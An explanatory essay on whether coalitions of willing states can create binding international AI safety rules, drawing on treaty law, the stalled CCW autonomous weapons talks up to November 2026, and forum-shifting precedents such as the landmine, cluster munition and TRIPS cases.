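# Can coalitions of willing states create binding AI safety rules? Forum-shifting, norm entrepreneurship and the lessons of the weapon bans

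## Binding rules, norms and the forums that make them

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, and the main way governments set common rules on dangerous technologies. Some bodies that negotiate weapons treaties work by consensus, which means a single participating state can block a text by objecting. Groups of states have sometimes responded by negotiating elsewhere. This is how they agreed to ban antipersonnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both times without the United States, Russia or China.

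If one objecting state can stop an international treaty limiting dangerous AI, can the other states make an effective rule without that state?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the leading companies building them are in the United States and China. Proposed limits address two main sources of harm. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by the legal researchers Villalobos and Maas, describes these as misuse and the increasingly hazardous capabilities that emerge in advanced systems. Some of the treaty proposals it collects would set strict safety rules for certain kinds of AI development, and others would halt particular types of system worldwide.

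### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the ground rules for making treaties. Turning a draft into an obligation takes several separate acts, and a state can stop after any of them.

Negotiation ends with adoption, the formal act that fixes the treaty's wording. Normally, every state that took part in the drafting must consent. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt the text, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not commit any of those states to join.

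Signature comes next, and for most treaties with many members it does not commit a state to the treaty either. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a guide for governments, the usual form is signature subject to ratification. By signing, a state signals that it means to go further. In the meantime, it must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and even that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

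A state consents to a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, not just signing it. To ratify, the state deposits a formal document, often with the UN Secretary-General. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, with the same effect. Even specialists sometimes confuse signing with ratifying. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) wrote in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that 124 states ratified the landmine treaty in December 1997. Nearly all of the states at that month's ceremony only signed, and the treaty did not enter into force until March 1999.

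Entry into force is the last step. A treaty normally sets its own condition for this, such as a number of ratifications. If it doesn't, the default under the Vienna Convention is that every negotiating state must first consent, which would restore the veto of any reluctant participant. States adopted the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the UN compiled its *Treaty Reference Guide*.

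From then on, each party must perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. The treaty binds states, but private companies build most frontier AI, so an AI treaty would change little until each party wrote its rules into national law and enforced them.

### States that stay out

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state consents, and Article 35 requires the state to accept the obligation expressly and in writing. If 120 governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train an AI model, a laboratory in a country outside the agreement could still exceed the cap at home, though the parties could regulate what it did on their territory.

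Customary international law is unwritten and binds states in general, whether or not they have joined any treaty. According to the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a customary rule requires a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law. Habit alone is not enough, nor is a widespread belief that something should be illegal. A treaty rule can become custom if enough states come to follow it because they accept it as law. Much of the Vienna Convention has that status. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but American officials treat many of its provisions as law.

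A coalition might hope that its AI treaty would harden into custom and so catch the states that refused to join. The International Court of Justice gave that hope some support in 1969, in the North Sea Continental Shelf cases. Very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough, the judges wrote, even without much time passing, provided it included the states whose interests were specially affected. (The treaty before them fell short.)

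For frontier AI the proviso is a serious obstacle. In the International Law Commission's view, assessing whether a practice is general requires looking at the states most involved in the activity. It is hard to see how a rule about training frontier models could pass that test if it went against the practice of the United States and China, where the leading developers are. The Commission adds that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. In its example on foreign investment, it counts the states that receive capital as well as those that export it, so a coalition could argue that countries exposed to AI harms count too. That would add to the states whose practice matters, but the United States and China would still be among them.

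A state that obeys a treaty because it is a party provides no evidence of customary law, since it is only keeping its promise. The useful evidence comes from non-parties that follow the rule anyway. This is in tension with the Court's remark about widespread participation, because as more states join, fewer remain whose conduct could show that the rule is custom.

Even where a customary rule emerges, a state can exempt itself by objecting while the rule is forming. Under the persistent objector rule, as the International Law Commission states it, the exemption lasts as long as the objection does. The state has to object clearly, tell other states, and repeat the objection whenever silence would suggest the state had dropped it. An objection made after the rule has formed is too late. States have sometimes found it hard to keep objecting. Several opposed a 12-mile limit for territorial waters,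 preferring three, four or six miles, but gave way as part of a wider bargain on the law of the sea. The Commission leaves open how the persistent objector rule applies to peremptory norms, the small class of rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

Still, a plain statement is enough to register an objection, and a government with a large AI industry to protect could easily make one in time. If enough states object, no customary rule forms at all, so no state needs an exemption. Custom therefore offers a coalition a slow and uncertain route to binding an unwilling major power.

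### Norms, declarations and treaty obligations

A coalition might produce norms as well as law. A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for a given kind of actor, here states, and it may exist with or without a legal text. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of American officials in the 1990s, who felt compelled to explain why their country had to keep using landmines in South Korea. No treaty obliged the United States to give them up, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that without a norm against mines there would have been nothing to explain. The example is weak evidence of restraint, since the mines stayed, and Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish the strength of a norm from any change in conduct.

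A political declaration is a text in which governments state aims without taking on legal duties. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, from the first of a series of international AI safety summits. Both the United States and China endorsed it, but a government that ignores it breaks no law. Whether a document is binding depends on whether its parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. States often choose the word "declaration" to show that they intend nothing binding, according to the *Treaty Reference Guide*, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

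A treaty obligation is a duty that a state accepts by ratifying a treaty. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, for example, must never use antipersonnel mines. A party that kept using them in Korea would have breached the treaty, but the United States, which was not a party, only had to justify itself.

A non-binding text can gain legal force over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when it was adopted in 1948, but some of its provisions later became binding as customary international law. A resolution of an international body cannot create custom by itself, however, as the International Law Commission concluded. States have to act on it in the belief that the law requires them to.

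### Decision rules and the choice of forum

Whether a draft is adopted depends a good deal on how the negotiating body makes decisions. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN framework under which talks on autonomous weapons have dragged on for years, works by consensus, while other forums do not.

| Decision rule | What it takes to adopt a text | What one objecting state can do | Example |
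|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No participating state objects | Block the text | CCW |
| Two-thirds vote | Two-thirds of states present and voting | Vote against it and stay out | Default for treaty conferences under the Vienna Convention |
| Simple majority | More than half of the votes | Vote against it and stay out | Ordinary resolutions of the UN General Assembly |
| Self-selected membership | Agreement among states that chose to take part on the organisers' terms | Decline to take part | The landmine ban talks of 1997 |

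Self-selected membership settles who takes part, but the participants still need a way to make decisions. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, observe that clubs such as the G7 and the OECD, two groupings of mostly rich democracies, can often move faster than broader bodies because their members already hold similar views. The drawback is that the states easiest to gather may have the least to give up. Consensus is slow, but if the states whose cooperation matters most take part, a text adopted by consensus has at least met no formal objection from them.

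A vote in any of these bodies settles only the treaty's text. An outvoted state still has to ratify the treaty before it is bound. Deciding by vote instead of consensus therefore means that a state can no longer block the others, but can still refuse to join.

Forum-shifting means moving a negotiation from one international body to another, or to a new one, to get a different result. A norm entrepreneur is a person, group or state that works to persuade others to adopt a new norm. The landmine ban involved both forum-shifting and norm entrepreneurship, but either can happen without the other.

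The women's suffrage movement had famous norm entrepreneurs, including Elizabeth Cady Stanton in the United States and Emmeline Pankhurst in England, and it did not need to shift negotiations to another forum. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, it took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. No international organisation had written the norm into its rules before adoption sped up.

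In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries moved intellectual property out of the UN agency responsible for it and into the trade talks that later created the World Trade Organization. There they could offer access to their markets and attach trade penalties to the rules. They relied mostly on bargaining power and made little use of moral persuasion.

### What "effective" means

People who disagree about whether the weapon bans worked are often applying different tests. They may be judging whether states adopt the rule, whether member states obey it, or whether the weapons do less harm.

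Adoption is the easiest to check, since the text and the list of parties are public. Checking obedience takes reporting or inspection, and high obedience can mislead, because a rule that requires little is easy to obey. Villalobos and Maas raise this worry about a framework convention on AI, a treaty that sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later agreements. They favour one but warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier framework conventions unless it includes strong obligations on some issues from the start.

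A fall in harm is what matters to the people at risk, but it is the hardest effect to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rule. If fewer people step on mines ten years after a ban, the ban may be part of the reason, but so may the end of a war or a well-funded clearance programme.

A coalition can create a binding treaty that its members obey without changing how AI is developed. If a hundred states, none of them home to a frontier developer, ratified a ban on training models above a certain size, the treaty could enter into force and every member would comply because none had any such training to stop. The same models would still come out on the same dates. Finnemore and Sikkink would say that such a treaty lacks its critical states, whose support a norm needs to achieve its practical aim. In the landmine case, a country that neither made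 nor used mines was not critical.

A government that never joins a treaty may still change its conduct because defying the treaty's rules has become embarrassing or expensive, which reduces harm in places where the treaty has no legal force.

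## How a consensus rule stalled the autonomous weapons talks

An autonomous weapon can pick out and attack a target without a person intervening. Governments have been discussing rules for such weapons in the CCW since 2013, and in November 2026 nearly a hundred of them wanted to start negotiating a treaty. The United States and Russia blocked this, which they could do because the CCW decides by consensus. The conference settled for two more years of drafting and left open whether the result will be binding.

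### Where one state can block

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its parties add a protocol for each type of weapon, and each state chooses which to join. In May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 parties belonged to the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an account of the conference documents by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. That protocol is an encouraging precedent for a rule on autonomous weapons, because states banned the lasers before anyone had used them.

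A new protocol binds only the states that join it, so a state doesn't need a veto to avoid being bound. The consensus rule also lets it stop other states from adopting the protocol among themselves within the CCW. A government might well want that power, because even a ban it never joined could make its weapons harder to defend in public.

A state can use the consensus rule to block progress long before there is a final text. The parties must first agree on a mandate, which sets out what a working group may produce. If one state refuses to include the word "negotiate", the group can only discuss or draft. A conference also needs an agenda and rules of procedure, and a state can block either, for instance because it objects to the rights of observers. Once drafting begins, the same state can withhold its agreement over single words. It can also block the finished protocol by objecting to its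 adoption.

The annual meeting of the CCW's parties in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring group. The meeting's president, Arthur Kafeero of Uganda, had taken the post on the understanding that it would be short. Delegations skipped the general debate, set the dates for 2026 and went straight to the final report.

States in the CCW had already failed to agree on bans for landmines and cluster munitions before coalitions negotiated those bans elsewhere.

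### Thirteen years of talks

In 2013 the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties.

Seven years later the group still had no draft. In November 2023 the parties gave it a new mandate, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a voluntary text, so governments that disagreed about the goal could all accept the wording. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, this was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible.

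The Netherlands chaired the group and wrote a "rolling text", a draft it revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 states, that the text was unfinished but already a "sufficient basis for negotiations". The group did not finish that year. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 70 of them CCW parties, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

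Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of a campaign for a treaty, but it published the list of states and the statements behind its count. Seventy states are a majority of the 128 parties but fewer than the two-thirds that a treaty conference would normally need, so on this count the text might not have passed even in a body that voted. The same researchers counted 130 states worldwide that support a binding instrument in general terms.

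The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, so neither the United States nor Russia objected. The text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes attacks in which the person planning or carrying them out decides on the specific target and the timing. Under the text, responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine, and states should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command. States should also limit the types of target and the length and area of an operation, and be able to shut the weapon down where feasible. They should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

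To reach agreement, the group gave up on banning anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross observed in a working paper, summarised by 日本時事新聞, that the experts could not agree on prohibitions and mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour the user cannot predict had wide support but did not reach the final version. Reaching Critical Will noted that some participants had already complained early in 2026 that agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing from the draft. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

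### The November 2026 conference

The expert group's mandate was running out, so the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what came next. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they met informally all week and could not carry out the conference's purpose of formally reviewing how the convention was working.

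They did manage to bargain over a new mandate for the expert group. 日本時事新聞 sets out the rival proposals:

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
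| Draft mandate in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The American plan would have run for five years, with a report to the next review conference in 2031. The United States argued in its working paper that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia said that existing humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, already governs these weapons.

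The seven states wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussion. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Early on 21 November, after a night of talks, the parties agreed that the expert group should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments fought over the verb because "negotiate" would have signalled that a treaty was the aim. Rauf said the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed, at Russia's insistence. The final document does not name the states that objected or record their reasons.

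The experts will meet for ten days each year, starting on 1 March 2027. They are to recommend in their 2028 report whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which covered only elements of a possible instrument. It covers the instrument itself, sets a deadline and expressly allows for a protocol. Thöni said the experts now had to work out which weapons humanitarian law could ban and which it should regulate, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

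The Red Cross regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called it a missed opportunity, though it thought the number of governments in favour had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots said that the parties had weakened the mandate so much that it no longer offered a real path to a treaty. The critics are right about the consensus rule. The group must adopt its report by consensus, including the recommendation on legal force, so any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block the recommendation in 2028. Even if the recommendation passed, the same state could object again when the parties met to consider a protocol.

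### Large majorities in New York

The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to pass a resolution. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved one on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly then votes on the text.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152 for |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166 for |
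| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | (committee stage only) |

The totals vary partly because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their support between the committee and Assembly votes, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the final count for 2025.

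The list of opponents has changed more than the totals. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) shows that Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against in committee in 2023. On 29 October 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus. North Korea and Israel had abstained three years earlier, and the United States had not voted against. Support stayed at around 160 states, but several governments with advanced or fast-growing arsenals moved towards open opposition, the opposite of what a coalition would hope for as a norm spreads.

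China has taken a middle position. It abstained in committee in 2023 and again in October 2026, which let it avoid a dispute with the majority without committing to anything. In September 2026 Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations, but not China. In 2022 China proposed that the expert group prohibit what it called unacceptable autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal systems that, among other things, act with no human control and cannot be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban that narrow would restrict China little.

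### Why the votes have not produced a treaty

A resolution of this kind does not bind the states that vote for it. The Assembly can open treaty negotiations by majority, as it did for the nuclear ban treaty, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons have asked for much less. In 2023 governments asked the Secretary-General for a report on their views. A year later they approved talks in New York that would include all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 they called on the CCW to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports. The October 2026 resolution urged the CCW's parties to move on to negotiations, but they declined three weeks later.

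So the 163 votes measure support for asking the CCW to act, not willingness to negotiate elsewhere without the United States and Russia. A government gives up almost nothing by casting such a vote, and some of the 163 may have backed the text because it kept the matter in a forum where the major military powers have a veto. Even the core supporters have been careful about leaving that forum. The 42 sponsors of Brazil's joint statement of September 2025 said they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", and the version that 47 states backed a year later kept those words.

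Governments have also tried voluntary texts on military uses of AI more broadly. The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use in 2023 and invited others to endorse it. Summits in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 each ended with a non-binding document. China endorsed the Hague document but not the Seoul one.

The major powers have a mixed record of supporting even talks that could not lead directly to a treaty, which suggests that binding force is not their only objection. In 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee considered a resolution on military AI whose main new feature was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation saw in it an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance,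 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

A separate resolution that year demanded continued human control over nuclear weapons as states bring AI into their command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a UN press summary. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted no, but China did not.

### The case for consensus

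Japan has made the fullest defence of staying in the CCW. In a 2024 submission to the UN, its government wrote that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons with no human involvement. It wanted "effective rules" more than legally binding ones, and argued that rules would work only if the states with advanced technology helped make them. The votes of Japan's neighbours strengthen this argument. Russia and North Korea voted against the October 2026 resolution, and China abstained. A protocol without those three would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs, as 日本時事新聞 points out.

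There is some evidence that the method can work. The United States, Russia and China all joined the laser protocol after the CCW adopted it by consensus. The expert group's September 2026 text also gives every later negotiation a definition of autonomous weapons that no major military power objected to. A breakaway group would have had to write its own definition, which the United States could have dismissed as the work of states without the technology.

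But the laser ban is a weak guide to the talks on autonomous weapons. No army depended on blinding lasers when the ban was adopted in 1995, whereas countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. The longer the talks last, the more the participating states would have to give up. Keeping those states in the talks also does not guarantee that they will ratify the result. The defence of consensus therefore depends on the prediction that governments that help write a rule will later join it. Thirteen years of talks have produced no binding rule that could test this prediction.

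Supporters of a treaty could instead copy the Oslo process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. Rauf, giving a personal view, said that the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW if it remains blocked. Whether they leave will depend, in Rauf's account, on what the expert group achieves in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority has the political will to act.

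In a separate process, states could make decisions by vote and restore the bans that the experts dropped. Brazil, Ireland and Norway led the push for negotiations in November, according to Lex International, and would be natural organisers. They would first have to find out how many of the governments that signed up to negotiate "within the CCW" would join talks outside it.

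## When moving a negotiation to another forum pays

Governments that give up on reaching agreement in the CCW could move talks on autonomous weapons to an existing body, such as the UN General Assembly, or set up their own, as Norway did for cluster munitions. They could also leave the CCW, although neither move requires it. Political scientists and lawyers have studied such moves in fields from patents to refugee policy, and they disagree about who benefits.

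### Switching, creating and leaving

*Forum-shifting and Contests of Principles* (Braithwaite and Drahos 2020, first printed in 2000) describes forum-shifting as a tactic of the powerful. Before the Second World War, governments had too few international bodies to choose between. In the decades of American dominance that followed, the United States often had a choice. When it faced defeat in one organisation, it moved the issue to another, pursued it in two at once so that they competed for American favour, or walked out.

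A state that leaves an organisation in protest hopes the organisation will adopt friendlier policies to win it back. The United States did this to UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, which stood to lose American money. The tactic only works if the other members want the state to stay. Russia, for example, would probably not mind if Ireland left the CCW.

Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, cover coalitions as well as single powers. They call a move to an existing body with a more favourable mandate or decision rule "regime shifting", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Laurence Helfer. When a coalition builds a new body to challenge an old one, they call it "competitive regime creation", and they count the landmine and cluster munition bans as examples. In both kinds of move, the dissatisfied states often keep their seats in the old body and withdraw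 only some of their support.

The threat to move should often be enough. Morse and Keohane reason that an organisation will normally adapt if its unhappy members have somewhere else to go, because it would otherwise lose authority. It may not adapt if the other members doubt the threat, or if a member with a veto prefers deadlock to change. The CCW has both problems. The treaty's supporters have offered to negotiate "within the CCW", which makes their threat to leave less believable, and their opponents hold a veto there.

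Outside pressure has changed a consensus rule at least once. The UN Security Council keeps a list of people whose assets states must freeze because of suspected links to Al-Qaida, and its committee used to need consensus to take a name off. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the European Union's regulation applying the sanctions to Yassin Kadi because it denied him a proper defence. The Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. In 2011, after another European judgment against the sanctions, it changed the rule so that if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the committee now needs consensus to keep it on. By 2013, this process had taken 26 people off the list, and only three requests had failed. The court had unusual leverage, though, since its rulings could stop 27 countries from applying the sanctions.

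A coalition without that kind of hold may still gain from moving to another forum, even at a short-term loss. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* notes that rival institutions reduce what states gain from cooperating in the short run. Accepting that loss shows that the dissatisfied states are serious, which can make a later settlement between the two institutions possible. On this view, a breakaway treaty could be worth having even if it achieved little itself, provided it restarted talks in the original forum.

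### How intellectual property moved into the trade talks

In the late 1970s, American companies began to complain about weak patent protection in developing countries. They asked the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, to tighten the Paris Convention, a treaty on patents. Developing countries instead wanted to lower the standards that applied to them. Each country had one vote in WIPO, so the rich countries could not get stricter rules adopted.

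The Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), offered another forum for negotiating intellectual property rules. According to Morse and Keohane, developing countries misread the agenda and expected the intellectual property talks to deal mainly with counterfeit goods. The United States pushed for much more and threatened trade sanctions. Governments that disliked the change of venue went along with it because they feared being shut out of the new trading system.

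In 1994 the members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) adopted the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which was almost identical to a take-it-or-leave-it draft from GATT's secretariat. TRIPS sets minimum standards for every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and members can enforce them through the WTO's dispute procedure. *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell, 2010) describes the domestic changes TRIPS required as profound and costly. The rich countries also announced that they would withdraw from the old GATT once the new WTO agreement, which included TRIPS, was in place, so a developing country could not reject the package and keep its existing trade terms.

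The United States left a body where it could be outvoted for GATT, which worked by consensus and where any member could in principle object. The landmine coalition did the reverse. The decision rule alone therefore doesn't explain why the move helped the United States. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) explains how consensus can produce lopsided results. Strong states bring in power from outside the rules, and this "invisibly" weights the bargaining. A government with a formal right to block a deal is unlikely to use it if doing so would mean losing its export markets.

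The weapon-ban coalitions had nothing comparable to threaten the United States with.

After the move, WIPO's members instructed it to help countries meet their TRIPS obligations, which left it in a supporting role for years. But it later recovered some of its standing as a place to negotiate treaties, partly because the WTO's own talks had stalled.

### Strict rules or many members

A coalition that leaves reluctant states behind can agree on stricter rules, but those rules cover fewer states. A small model shows when stricter rules are worth the lost coverage. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real treaty.

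Suppose ten states are negotiating a limit on a dangerous activity. State 1 will accept a strictness of at most 1, state 2 at most 2, and so on up to state 10. Under consensus, the limit can be no stricter than level 1, because state 1 would object to anything higher. All ten states join, and adding up their strictness gives a total restraint of 10. If a coalition sets the limit at level 5 instead, only states 5 to 10 join, but six members at level 5 give a total of 30. Level 6 also gives 30, with five members, but the total falls at stricter levels. At level 10, only state 10 joins, and the total is 10 again.

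The coalition does three times as well as consensus if all ten states count equally. But state 1 might carry out 90 percent of the dangerous activity and the other nine about 1.1 percent each. If we weight each state's strictness by its share of the activity, consensus scores 1.0, since level 1 applies to everything. The six coalition members carry out only 6.7 percent of the activity, so their level-5 rule scores about 0.33.

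| Arrangement | Total restraint | Score weighted by activity |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus: ten states at level 1 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Coalition: six states at level 5, no rule for the rest | 30 | 0.33 |
| Coalition at level 5, other four states at level 1 | 34 | 1.27 |
| Each state at its own maximum | 55 | 1.50 |

In general, a coalition achieves more than consensus when its share of the activity, multiplied by the strictness of its limit, exceeds the strictness of the limit that consensus would produce. A level-5 coalition therefore needs more than 20 percent of the activity to beat a level-1 consensus. In this example, the coalition would exceed that share if state 1 had less than 70 percent.

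A coalition deciding whether to leave should compare its own treaty with the text the old forum is likely to adopt, if any. If state 1 refused any limit, consensus would score zero and even 0.33 would be an improvement. The record on autonomous weapons is closer to this case.

The table also shows a benefit of preserving the old forum. If the six states adopt their stricter rule while the other four keep to level 1, the combined score is 1.27, better than either arrangement alone. Something similar happened with landmines and cluster munitions, where the CCW stayed in place with its weaker standards after the coalitions had written their bans.

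Because the activity is so concentrated, however, most of the possible gain would come from state 1, which stayed out. Moving it up one level would add 0.9 to the score, nearly three times what the six coalition members achieve together. Shifting forums is therefore worthwhile if the willing states hold enough of the activity themselves, or if their treaty can later change how other states behave.

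The Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for stopping shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, began with a small group of states that had enough resources to act. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, but the ship went free two days later because nobody had legal grounds to seize the cargo. The United States launched the initiative in 2003 instead of trying to rewrite the law of the sea. Its ten partners could contribute navies and intelligence, and the participants sought boarding agreements with countries whose flags many foreign ships fly. By late 2012 more than a hundred states were taking part, including Russia, but not China, India, Brazil or South Africa.

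### How real is the trade-off?

The trade-off in the model arises because every member must accept the same level. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, showed that for a broad class of problems the trade-off disappears once states can set their policies at different levels. In the example, letting each state go as far as it is willing gives a total of 55 and a weighted score of 1.5.

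A weapon ban can't easily use this solution because the point of a ban is that everyone gives up the same thing. An AI treaty would have more room to vary duties, for instance by placing heavier testing duties on countries with frontier developers than on countries without any. But the country with most of the activity would then have to accept the heaviest duties, and in the model it is also the least willing.

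Studies of treaties give only limited support to the idea of a trade-off between how much an agreement demands and how many states join. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, which examines the world trade system, notes that the few studies comparing agreements at their creation found little sign that larger ones demanded less. *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2017) separated the features that can make a treaty demanding and found that specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Offers of assistance increased participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures tended to increase it too.

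That is encouraging for a coalition that wants inspections in its treaty, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because governments may write monitoring into treaties mainly when they expect the important states to accept it. A finding about treaties in general is also of little use for predicting whether a particular country would let inspectors into its AI laboratories.

### What the model leaves out

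A new forum's membership can grow. In January 2009, 75 states signed up to the International Renewable Energy Agency, which Germany had promoted because it thought the older International Energy Agency focused too much on fossil fuels. Four years later, well over a hundred states had signed, including the United States, which had resisted the new body at first. The older agency had also apparently become more positive about renewables. Joining an agency that promotes wind and solar power requires little of a government, so a ban on something governments value would probably gain members more slowly.

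The coalition also has to add the right states as it grows. In the concentrated version of the model, if states 2, 3 and 4 joined at level 5, the coalition would include every state but one and still score only 0.5. Even at level 10, its nine members would score no higher than a level-1 consensus.

The arithmetic also leaves out any pressure the treaty puts on outsiders, which could raise the score even if no new states join. Morse and Keohane accept that such pressure may work even when the challengers are weak. In 1976 the UN General Assembly criticised the International Monetary Fund for lending to South Africa under apartheid. The Assembly had no prospect of forcing the Fund to change, but Morse and Keohane suggest that its criticism may have contributed to a shift in opinion in rich countries that ended in restrictions on such loans.

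A strict limit might also drive dangerous work from the coalition to non-members with worse safety standards. This matters more for activities that can relocate easily, and a company can move some kinds of computing abroad faster than an army can change the weapons it relies on.

### Drezner's objection

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (2007) that extra forums mainly help powerful states, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as an opportunity for the states that create them. In his account, a single clear set of rules restrains a powerful state because everyone can see when it breaks them. With several sets of rules, the state can choose the one that suits it and say that it is complying.

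In the dispute over genetically modified food, for example, the United States appeals to WTO rules, under which Europe would have to prove that the products are unsafe. The European Union appeals to the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety treaty that allows precaution without such proof. No international court has clear authority to decide which takes precedence, and Drezner expects such deadlocks to favour whichever side can punish the other. A small country needs more than a favourable ruling. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO case against the American ban on offshore internet gambling but had few means of making the United States comply.

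States also need lawyers and technical experts to keep up with each forum, and large governments have these while small ones often lack them. Drezner accepts that small states can shop for forums too, but thinks they gain less from it.

Evidence from election monitoring supports part of this. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity Symposium* (Alter, Meunier and colleagues, 2007), Judith Kelley examined 577 monitoring missions between 1980 and 2004. When at least one organisation denounced elections, 22 other missions endorsed them and 34 stayed ambiguous. Some governments had picked their monitors with this in mind. In 1992 Kenya's president invited the Commonwealth, which seemed likely to be friendly, and refused two American groups. Still, the monitors agreed in most cases, and governments then found their criticism harder to dismiss.

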